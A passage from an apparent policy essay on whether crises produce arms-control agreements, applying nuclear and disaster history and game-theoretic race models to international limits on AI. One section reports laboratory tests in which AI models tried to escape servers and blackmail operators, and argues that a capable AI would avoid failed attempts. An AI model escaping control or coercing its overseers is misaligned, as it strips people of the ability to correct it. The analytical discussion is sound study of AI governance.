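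Laird and Packard's understanding of the American interest changed twice in about a year because of votes and debates in the Senate, which is also a problem for the view that state interests produced the agreements. If interests can change that quickly, it is easy to find some that fit any treaty after it is signed, just as it is easy to call a crisis frightening after restraint has followed.

### Why inspections can prevent a deal

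*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a more testable version of the view. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer a deal that keeps the balance between them and saves the money. Each may fear that the other will cheat, but a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that these inspections are the main obstacle to a deal, because information that exposes cheating may also help the other side to attack.

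In a simplified example with invented numbers, country A inspects country B, which might cheat. Let *p* be the chance that A catches B before the cheating pays off. B would gain 40 by cheating successfully and lose 60 if caught, because the deal would end. B complies if 60*p* is at least 40(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 0.4.

Raising the detection chance *p* means showing A's inspectors more. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 30 to A, and breaking it to exploit what the inspectors have learned is worth 50*p*. A keeps the deal as long as 50*p* is no more than 30, so *p* can't go above 0.6. Any inspections that give a *p* between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfy both countries, so agreement is possible.

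Now suppose B keeps the banned weapons next to its other military secrets, so exploiting the inspections is worth 100*p* to A. A will break the deal if *p* is above 0.3, but B will still cheat if *p* is below 0.4. No level of inspection works, though both countries would prefer a deal that held to no deal.

The published model is a repeated game in which arming takes time and may fail, but a deal still requires that the monitoring needed to deter cheating be no more than the inspected state can safely allow. The model also implies that if inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. In the example, a 99 percent chance of detection would still deter B even if it stood to gain 4,000 from cheating.

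Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that hid them also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

A state can avoid the problem if it can watch its rival from outside. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why, between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch being built, but did not limit armies or aircraft. The test ban fits too, since it exempted underground tests, which would have required inspectors to monitor. According to a secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote, Moscow's main worry about inspections was military, because access to its territory "might yield additional target information". The Americans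 sometimes proposed inspections they would not have thought safe for themselves, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

This is a good explanation of what the 1963 treaty covered. It doesn't explain why governments agreed to it that year, because they could already detect atmospheric tests from abroad in 1959.

### Dual-use technology and AI

Many technologies have both military and civilian uses, which can make the trade-off worse. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. If the technology is also used throughout the rest of the armed forces and the economy, close inspection reveals much more than whether a country is keeping its promise.

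Rockets became easier to limit by treaty as the military and civilian versions became more distinct. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and reconnaissance satellites had improved, so SALT I needed no inspectors. In the 1978–79 talks on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, Soviet negotiators kept asking for the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one.

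Nuclear power is an intermediate case. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but nuclear plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's forces, so governments have been willing to let inspectors in.

AI looks hard to limit by agreement. A military AI system and a commercial one may differ only in their code or training, and armed forces and companies are building AI into almost everything. An inspector who saw enough to tell the two systems apart could learn a great deal about both. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on conduct, such as not using AI to attack certain targets, than on what each may build. But the other side would discover a violation of such an agreement only after the damage was done.

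The economist Li Gan models a pause in AI development between two rival powers in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The pause can hold only while each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could move ahead faster, and monitoring has to improve. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the agreement can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If Coe and Vaynman are right about the secrets it exposes, a pause would be harder to sustain than Gan estimates.

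People who hold the interests view think an AI shock matters only if it changes what governments expect to gain or lose from an agreement. Suppose a gang used an open-weight model to shut down hospitals in both the United States and China. The two governments might share information about such gangs, because both would gain and neither would give up much. They would have no new reason to open their military data centres to each other. On this view, they might also reach an agreement without any shock if each expected to benefit. In *Future European Contributions to Arms Control*, Maurer even advises European countries to compete harder first, so that their adversaries have a reason to negotiate seriously.

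### The reply: something changed after October 1962

Defenders of the fear explanation answer that most of these interests predated the missile crisis. Moscow already worried about a German bomb, and the public already worried about fallout, but the two sides had been negotiating since 1958 without success. CNA attributes this failure to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's desire to beat the other in public opinion. Khrushchev broke the testing moratorium with a series of tests in 1961 and signed a ban in 1963, after the crisis.

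AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from the American diplomats' association, concludes that the crisis gave "the first impetus" to real arms control. "First" is hard to defend, because the crisis followed three years of talks and a moratorium that had held for nearly as long. But the crisis probably did make a difference. The treaty may also have depended on the split with China and the heavy testing of 1961–62, which left both sides with less need for atmospheric tests. All three came shortly before the treaty, and one case can't show which were necessary. The hotline is harder to explain by state interests, because faster communication had been in both countries' interest for years and they arranged it only after the crisis.

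The model can also account for fear. In the example where no deal was possible, suppose a crisis frightens B's leaders into putting their loss from the deal's collapse at 120 instead of 60. B then complies at any *p* of 0.25 or more, and A still keeps the deal up to 0.3, so an agreement is possible between those values. The two explanations could then be told apart only by what they imply frightened leaders will refuse. If the interests view is right, they will go on refusing anything that exposes them to attack. Khrushchev did refuse, and six months after Cuba he was hinting that he would withdraw even his offer of three inspections a year.

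In Gan's model, two countries may keep racing even when a pause would benefit both, since neither gains by stopping alone. A shock could therefore also lead to a pause without changing either country's interests, if it convinced each government that the other was now ready to stop.

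## The view that a shock works only where the conditions are already in place

People who hold the third view think a crisis can speed up an agreement only if one was already possible. Two frightened leaders may want an agreement that would benefit both their countries but have nothing concrete to sign, or be unable to make their own side comply. Proponents don't all list the same conditions, but four seem to fit the agreements of 1963. Both sides were visibly vulnerable, only governments had nuclear weapons, the leaders controlled those weapons, and workable measures were ready to adopt.

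### The four conditions

Mutual vulnerability means that each side can gravely harm the other and both know it. A government that feels safe has little reason to give anything up, and one that thinks its rival feels safe will expect the rival to refuse. The Baruch Plan failed in the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb (1945 to 1949). Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up in strategic forces, so agreements had to wait until the 1970s. This fits the treaties that limited numbers of weapons, but not the 1963 test ban, which the Soviet Union signed while it was still far behind. The two sides didn't need equal forces for that agreement, because each could already do the other terrible damage.

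A state monopoly matters because treaties bind governments. In 1963 only governments could carry out nuclear tests, and three of the four that had done so signed the ban. But private companies and research organisations develop most AI, as Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out.

Governments probably don't need a strict monopoly to reach an agreement, as long as they have enough control over anyone who could break it. Private companies such as DuPont made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments still agreed to restrict those chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. DuPont had opposed regulation but came to support it once it expected to profit from substitutes.

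Command authority is the power to decide whether to use a weapon and to have that decision obeyed. Khrushchev could promise to remove the missiles from Cuba and then remove them. Soviet officers on the island shot down an American U-2 without his approval, but he had enough control for Kennedy to deal with him. In Pakistan in early 1999, by contrast, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif's government signed the Lahore memorandum while the army was moving men into position at Kargil, and people still dispute how much Sharif knew.

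The remaining condition is that workable measures exist before the crisis. The United States had offered a partial test ban in 1959 and proposed faster communication between heads of government in April 1962. Without such proposals, officials have to invent a measure, find out whether it would work and persuade their own side, all while the crisis is still fresh in people's minds.

### Kingdon's policy windows

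The American political scientist John Kingdon developed a general version of this idea in 1984 from a study of the US federal government. He divided policymaking into three "streams". In the first, problems compete for policymakers' attention, and sometimes a disaster suddenly draws attention to one of them. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often with some other problem in mind. The third is politics, which determines whether the people in power have a reason and an opportunity to act. Major change becomes likely only when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide in a "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis write in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that most windows close before anyone can use them.

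Policy windows close because attention moves faster than policies can be developed. A proposal usually has to go through what Kingdon called "softening", in which other specialists question whether it would work, what it would cost and whether the public would accept it. People who want a policy therefore prepare it in advance and wait for a problem they can attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may stay focused on a problem only if they know a solution exists.

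The test ban fits this pattern fairly well. Its supporters had been working on it for years, the missile crisis renewed public concern about nuclear war, and by July 1963 the split with China had removed one of Khrushchev's reasons to refuse. But an agreement between rivals needs favourable politics in both countries at the same time, a complication that doesn't arise in Kingdon's study of one government.

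AI may already have had one such window. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, governments held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several of them founded AI safety institutes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) recounts that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" in its title with "action".

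Kingdon's framework is popular but has rarely been tested on questions like this one. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) found 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, more than half of them on health or governance. The same work also reports the common criticism that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. The framework is useful for identifying what might be missing before a crisis, but not for estimating how likely an agreement is.

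### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry created its own inspection body. Governments abroad studied the accident and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its voluntary safety standards, but nobody negotiated a treaty.

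The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Five months later, on 26 September, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose fallout might reach them, and the other provides for emergency help.

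Besides being a far worse accident, Chernobyl spread fallout across much of Europe, so other governments had a direct grievance, and its source was not seriously in doubt. The IAEA already had both superpowers as members and employed people who could draft a treaty. In 1984 and 1985 it had issued voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had just begun to promote openness, also had reason to show that he would cooperate. The comparison suggests five conditions: an existing institution, clear attribution, harm across borders, compatible political incentives and a ready solution.

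Other disasters partly support this list. When scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, a UN body was already working on the problem, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. COVID-19 harmed every country and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments argued about where the virus had come from. Their negotiations on a pandemic treaty lasted more than three years, and the United States stayed out of it. The Fukushima accident in 2011 got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, so an institution and clear attribution were evidently not enough in that case.

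These cases come up in discussions of AI because they are well known and well documented, which is a poor way to choose a sample. There are also too few of them to show that all five conditions are necessary. The Chernobyl conventions were modest, too. They dealt with warnings and assistance, much as the 1963 hotline dealt with communication, and governments didn't adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

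Two of the five conditions, attribution and an existing institution, are not among the four nuclear conditions. They probably mattered less in 1962, when everyone knew whose missiles were in Cuba and the two leaders could negotiate directly. They might matter a great deal after an AI accident that affected many countries.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, reach a similar conclusion from three other cases: the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. They think a crisis leads to lasting change when people see it as a shared problem, someone's authority to act is accepted, there is an established way to turn decisions into action, and the main parties' incentives are compatible.

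The financial crisis is their best example. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries could respond immediately. Even the new Financial Stability Board replaced an earlier forum. They write that crises "accelerate the use of these mechanisms, but rarely create them from scratch". They chose the three cases partly because the responses varied, so their study, too, can't show how often a crisis with the right conditions leads to nothing.

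### Shocks that speed up a race

A shock can also make competition worse. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected, and officials in Washington began to debate whether to build a hydrogen bomb. That October, a committee of scientific advisers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

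President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a less powerful one in August 1953.

This case is useful because most of the four conditions were present. Governments held all the weapons, Truman and Stalin controlled them, and Fermi and Rabi had at least outlined a measure that might not need inspectors. But the two countries were far from equally vulnerable. The United States had well over a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had hardly any, so Truman could still hope to stay ahead. The case is only suggestive, because distrust of Stalin might have prevented an agreement anyway.

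The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also led to a build-up. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States expanded its missile programmes. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Diplomacy remained possible after Sputnik, though, and test-ban talks and a moratorium on testing both began about a year after the launch.

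*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot on its own wouldn't slow a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a simplified version of the argument with invented numbers, two countries are racing to build such a system. If the system is safe, the country that builds it first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it is unsafe, both countries lose *D*, whichever of them built it. Each country has an 80 percent chance of building it safely.

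The winner can then expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2*D*, and the loser can expect −0.2*D*. The difference is 80, whatever the value of *D*. A warning shot that convinced both countries that *D* was 1,000 instead of 100 would make the race look much more dangerous, but the advantage of winning it would stay the same.

The result is worse if each country thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each gives itself a 90 percent chance of building the system safely and its rival an 80 percent chance. The advantage of being first is then 90 + 0.1*D*, so the warning shot raises it from 100 to 190. Both governments could therefore race harder because they took the warning seriously.

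However, this comparison assumes that somebody will build the system. If neither country does, both get zero. When *D* is 100, a country that expects to win prefers to race, because winning is worth 80 after allowing for the risk. When *D* is 1,000, winning is worth −10, so both countries would be better off if neither built it. After the shock, they share an interest in an agreement, but neither has a reason to stop alone. Whether they can reach an agreement depends on the conditions discussed above. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly allows that a severe enough warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

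Countries may also be less willing to reach an agreement if they assume that coming second in AI is worth nothing. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, points out that some arms control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A country that thought AI could give it a lasting monopoly might see no reason to accept either.

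### Warnings that go unheeded

AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a clear warning may never come. In laboratory tests, AI models have already tried to escape from servers and to blackmail their operators. The response, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025, was "a collective shrug", although some people around 2010 had expected such behaviour to make the world take notice. They expect each slightly more competent attempt to seem like old news, until one succeeds.

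They also think that a disaster big enough to alarm everyone would probably come from a fairly weak AI system, because a superintelligent one wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

This part of the argument holds only if AI goes quickly from being too weak to do much damage to being too capable to stop. If AI improves more gradually, or a dangerous system misjudges its chances, a serious attempt could fail in public. The laboratory incidents show that AI systems make unsuccessful attempts, but they don't show that one will be large enough to frighten governments.

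Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to respond badly even to a clear warning. Before COVID-19, biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks and "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pandemic might have come from a laboratory, but governments still didn't agree to ban the riskiest experiments. After the September 11 attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if enough people in government already wanted one. This is very close to Kingdon's point about solutions waiting for a problem.

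Several conditions must be met for a shock to lead to limits on AI development. The event has to be likely and come early enough for governments to respond. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must then blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready.

A cyberattack that shut down fuel pipelines would meet several of these criteria. It is likely enough, because hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign. It could easily happen while governments were still able to restrain AI. It would also be sudden, and vivid if it disrupted daily life. When hackers attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, the company stopped its deliveries and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for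 petrol. The attack in Ukraine was technically more sophisticated, but it lasted only hours and made little impression outside the security field.

The other criteria are harder to meet. After years of ransomware, another attack might not surprise anyone unless it was unusually destructive. Investigators might well find that the hackers had used AI, but the public would probably blame the hackers, or the foreign government behind them. AI companies would argue that defenders need the same models, as Anthropic did after the 2025 campaign. The policies most likely to be ready would improve computer security rather than limit AI.

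This is a demanding test because the attack would have to turn people against AI development itself. Governments could agree to warn each other about such attacks without any public backlash against AI. The line that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is one of these smaller measures. It is a response, but far less than Yudkowsky and Soares want.

### Preparing for a shock or acting without one

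People who think the conditions matter disagree about what to do next. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will accept binding limits without a crisis, so they want governments to prepare for one. They recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties now, with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks, and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They also want private channels between governments and technical tools for shutting down a dangerous model. Countries that don't prepare may have little say in the result, as happened to many poorer countries in the negotiations after the financial crisis.

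According to a paper published by Chatham House, a London institute, drafting is easier before a crisis because governments can show support without immediately committing money or settling the most disputed questions. This is also a weakness, because if negotiators put off enforcement, they will have to settle it during the emergency or leave it out, as the negotiators in Moscow left out underground tests.

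Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to prepare, but they think waiting for a shock before restraining AI would be a mistake. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes a more modest case for acting early. He warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, and recommends measures that would preserve it while requiring relatively little today. His proposal would be useful even if no shock came, whereas a treaty held in reserve is useful only if one comes in time.

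Governments may refuse to act now. *Architecture Without an Architect?* overstates the case when it claims that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. No disaster had happened in either place, and neither superpower had much to give up there. The United States and China have already invested heavily in AI, so early agreement is likely to be harder.

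## How often nuclear crises led to agreements

Rivals sometimes reach agreements without a scare, as they did with the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties, and some scares, such as Kargil, lead to no agreement. Cases like these are easy to miss. Someone looking for the cause of the hotline and the test ban will find the Cuban missile crisis a few months earlier, but a search that starts from agreements will miss the crises that produced none.

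The selection problem arises when someone infers what crises cause from only the crises that ended in agreement. Suppose that crises had no effect, and that two rivals signed an agreement in half of all two-year periods. Half of all crises would then be followed by an agreement within two years by chance. A historian who wrote about only those crises could still tell a convincing story about how frightened leaders came to sign each agreement.

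People who hope for a revival of arms control often base that hope on the Cuban missile crisis. *Crises as Catalysts*, a Not Even Past essay on the war in Ukraine, uses the missile crisis and its aftermath as a guide to how the end of that war might open the way to détente. That could happen, but one success doesn't show how often crises have this effect.

Sarah Bidgood, who researches nuclear diplomacy at the University of California, tested the claim that nuclear crises lead to arms control more directly, by examining what leaders did after several Cold War crises. In *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024), she concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim, and that a future crisis could even harm arms control. In her view, the outcome depends on what leaders already believed. In *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* (2025), she notes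 that Kennedy strongly supported arms control long before the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that the crisis only gave him an opportunity to act on it.

### Counting the crises

Bidgood studies individual cases, and the large datasets on crises serve other purposes. The International Crisis Behavior project covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, most of which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) uses 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises to study who won. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) counts only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if the change wasn't made, and it finds ten such threats since 1945.

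A count of the agreements that followed crises therefore needs its own rule. A simple rule is to count an agreement if the same two rivals reached it within 24 months of the crisis's end and it was a new agreement on nuclear weapons or nuclear risk. If they had two crises close together, the agreement counts only for the later one. The list below applies this rule to the crises in the earlier timeline, plus the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis.

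| Crisis | Rivals | Agreement within 24 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin blockade, 1948–49 | US, Soviet Union | None | No |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | US, China | None | No |
| Berlin, 1958–61 | US, Soviet Union | None before the Cuban crisis | No |
| Cuba, 1962 | US, Soviet Union | Hotline, June 1963 | Yes |
| Border clashes, 1969 | Soviet Union, China | None | No |
| US nuclear alert, 1973 | US, Soviet Union | Limit on the size of underground tests, July 1974 | Yes |
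| Able Archer, 1983 | US, Soviet Union | Hotline upgrade, July 1984 | Yes |
| Brasstacks, 1986–87 | India, Pakistan | Pledge not to attack nuclear facilities, December 1988 | Yes |
| Kargil, 1999 | India, Pakistan | None | No |
| Military standoff, 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Foreign secretaries' hotline, June 2004 | Yes |
| Air strikes, 2019 | India, Pakistan | None | No |
| War in Ukraine, from 2022 | US, Russia | None so far | Too early |
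| Four days of fighting, May 2025 | India, Pakistan | None so far | Too early |

Agreements followed five of the eleven crises that are old enough to judge, or 45 percent. That rate can't show whether crises made agreements more likely unless it is compared with how often the same rivals reached agreements when there had been no crisis.

The US–Soviet and Indian–Pakistani rivalries each included several crises, so they allow a comparison between crises and quiet periods. The comparison covers the US–Soviet rivalry from the end of the Berlin blockade to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, and the Indian–Pakistani rivalry from the end of Brasstacks to May 2025. It excludes each crisis and the 24 months after it from the quiet time, then divides what remains into 24-month periods and drops any shorter remainders. This gives 28 quiet periods to compare with nine crises.

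| | Agreement | No agreement | Share with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a crisis | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Quiet period | 10 | 18 | 36% |

Agreements were more common after crises, but there are far too few cases for a firm estimate. If the fifteen periods with agreements had been spread at random among the 37 periods, five or more would have followed crises about one time in four. The comparison also leaves out the Taiwan Strait and the Sino-Soviet clashes, neither of which led to an agreement, because each of those pairs of countries had only one crisis on the list.

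Whether the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement seems to have depended more on the date than on whether there had been a crisis. Before the Cuban missile crisis, they reached none in the five periods counted, two of which followed crises. From that crisis onwards, they reached an agreement after each of the three crises, but also in seven of the eleven quiet periods. By the 1970s they were signing one every year or two, so an agreement would have followed almost any crisis.

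### Agreements that no crisis preceded

Ten of the fifteen periods with an agreement were quiet. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 came more than four years after the missile crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after Washington and Moscow had reached an understanding that kept West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons. CNA says this understanding made the treaty possible. The 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed, SALT I and the INF Treaty also each came after at least two years without a crisis between the same rivals.

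Some of these agreements responded to danger, but not to a crisis. In one case, a long run of minor incidents was apparently enough to prompt an agreement. The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968, after American and Soviet ships had been bumping into each other and their aircraft had been passing dangerously close. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and representatives of the two navies signed an agreement in May 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

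The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came out of the SALT negotiations, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Once negotiators were meeting regularly, they could deal with a danger that had not yet caused a crisis.

Agreements don't reliably prevent the next crisis. The superpowers signed SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and had nuclear forces on alert the following year, as *Do more nukes really mean more nuclear crises?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015) notes.

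### Taiwan, Brasstacks and other doubtful cases

In August 1958 China began shelling islands near its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States sent a large naval force, and American commanders planned for the possible use of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev warned Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. The shelling eased in early October, and on October 31 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened test-ban talks in Geneva and began an informal moratorium on testing.

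This case belongs among the failures because the agreement followed the crisis by coincidence. Eisenhower had offered the talks and a suspension of American tests on 22 August, the day before the shelling began. China, the other party to the crisis, wasn't at the talks.

Brasstacks, an Indian military exercise in the winter of 1986–87, is harder to classify because neither India nor Pakistan had declared that it had nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan had not tested one. The size of the exercise made Pakistan fear an attack on its nuclear facilities. In December 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

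Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, trace the idea of an agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites back to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981. Three years later, Pakistan reportedly received intelligence that India and Israel were planning to attack its facilities at Kahuta. India worried that Pakistan might use its new American F-16s against Indian reactors. In 1985 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, reportedly proposed that the two countries promise not to attack such sites. Akhtar and Neog think Brasstacks may have added momentum, but they also credit the leaders' personal commitment. Gandhi held talks in Islamabad with Benazir Bhutto, who had just come to power, and the two countries' foreign secretaries signed the agreement.

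Brasstacks was therefore at most a partial cause. Osirak may have mattered more, which would weaken Cohen's claim that leaders learn very little from other people's experience, since Pakistan's leaders took the danger seriously after watching an attack on a third country. But the pledge not to attack nuclear facilities required little of either side, so it doesn't show that another country's disaster can produce a demanding agreement.

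Reasonable changes to the list move the result a long way.

| Change | Crises followed by an agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 11 | 45% |
| Count only agreements within 12 months | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Treat Ukraine and May 2025 as failures | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Leave out Brasstacks | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Add the India–Pakistan crises of 1990, 2008 and 2016 | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Treat Berlin as two crises, so that the Antarctic Treaty follows the one of 1958–59 | 6 of 12 | 50% |
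| Credit the 1963 agreements to Berlin as well as Cuba | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Count the test moratorium as a result of the Taiwan Strait crisis | 6 of 11 | 55% |

The most favourable combination gives eight of twelve, and the least favourable three of sixteen. The three extra South Asian crises are plausible additions. At a Brookings (2012) event, a speaker who had co-written a series of studies on India–Pakistan crises counted 1990 as one of them, and *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* treats the aftermath of the 2008 Mumbai attack as one of three major crises since the 1998 nuclear tests. With those three added and the quiet periods redrawn around them, agreements follow 42 percent of crises and occur in 39 percent of quiet periods, so the apparent effect of crises almost disappears.

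However, a long list of crises may be an unfair test of the idea that fear produces agreements. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* argues that leaders enter crises more readily when the risk of nuclear escalation is low, so mild crises should be common in any dataset. If fear produces agreements, few should be expected from these mild crises.

### Four crises without an agreement

#### Berlin, 1961

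At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, which he said would end Western rights in Berlin. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), he warned the American envoy John McCloy that summer that he would answer one new American division in Germany with two of his own, or as many as 200 if necessary. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August. In October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point for about sixteen hours before both sides pulled back.

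Arms control weakened during this crisis. On 1 September the Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear tests that had lasted since 1958, and the United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed that month on principles for future disarmament talks, but these did not limit any weapons.

Three of the four conditions for an agreement were present. Only governments could carry out nuclear tests, and both leaders controlled their forces well enough to move tanks forward and then back. A proposal was also ready. Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests on 3 September, but he turned it down.

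Of the four conditions, mutual vulnerability is the doubtful one. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States, and American officials knew it by that autumn. Testing larger warheads was one way for Khrushchev to compensate. But the Soviet Union was still behind when he signed much the same ban in 1963. Either he felt less exposed by then, or something other than the four conditions had changed.

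#### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

Soon after the first clashes in March 1969, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone the Chinese leaders. The Chinese operator reportedly called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. Ruhl's worry that China might ignore a hotline in a crisis therefore has a precedent.

In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The danger eased only after Kosygin met Premier Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September. They informally agreed to avoid further clashes and to hold border talks, which opened in October. The two countries signed no agreement on nuclear weapons and did not settle most of the border until 1991.

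Mao's fear was enough to start talks but not to produce a nuclear agreement, because two conditions were missing. The first was shared vulnerability. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but had hardly any means of delivering one to Soviet cities west of the Urals, so the vulnerability was mostly on China's side. The second was a measure ready to adopt. China had denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud, and the two governments had no arms control talks from which to take a proposal.

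#### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan already had many measures for reducing nuclear risk to choose from when they fought at Kargil. In the Lahore memorandum of February 1999, they had promised to give notice of missile tests, tell each other about nuclear accidents and review their hotlines. Each country was also vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* argues that these weapons were critical in keeping the Kargil and 2001–02 crises from becoming full-scale wars.

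The condition missing at Kargil was command authority. The Pakistani army's operation there gave India reason to doubt that a promise from Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, would bind the generals. In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf, one of the operation's planners, overthrew Sharif. India could now deal with the man who controlled the army, but it had little reason to trust him. When Musharraf met India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, at Agra in July 2001, they failed to agree on a joint statement.

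India and Pakistan carried out much of what they had promised at Lahore, but only after the 2001–02 standoff. The Stimson Center says both crises prolonged the deadlock over nuclear measures until a wider peace process began in 2004. That year, the two governments agreed on a hotline between their foreign secretaries. Their 2005 agreement on missile tests added a ban on test launches within 40 kilometres of the border. The agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, such as the one India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. In 2007 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident with a nuclear weapon that might spread fallout or start a nuclear war.

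The conditions explanation fits this sequence well, because the measures were ready and Musharraf could now speak for the army. The fear explanation also fits, given how frightened he was in May 2002. But the fear would have had to last a long time, since the hotline came twenty months after the standoff ended and the other two agreements took three years or more.

#### May 2025

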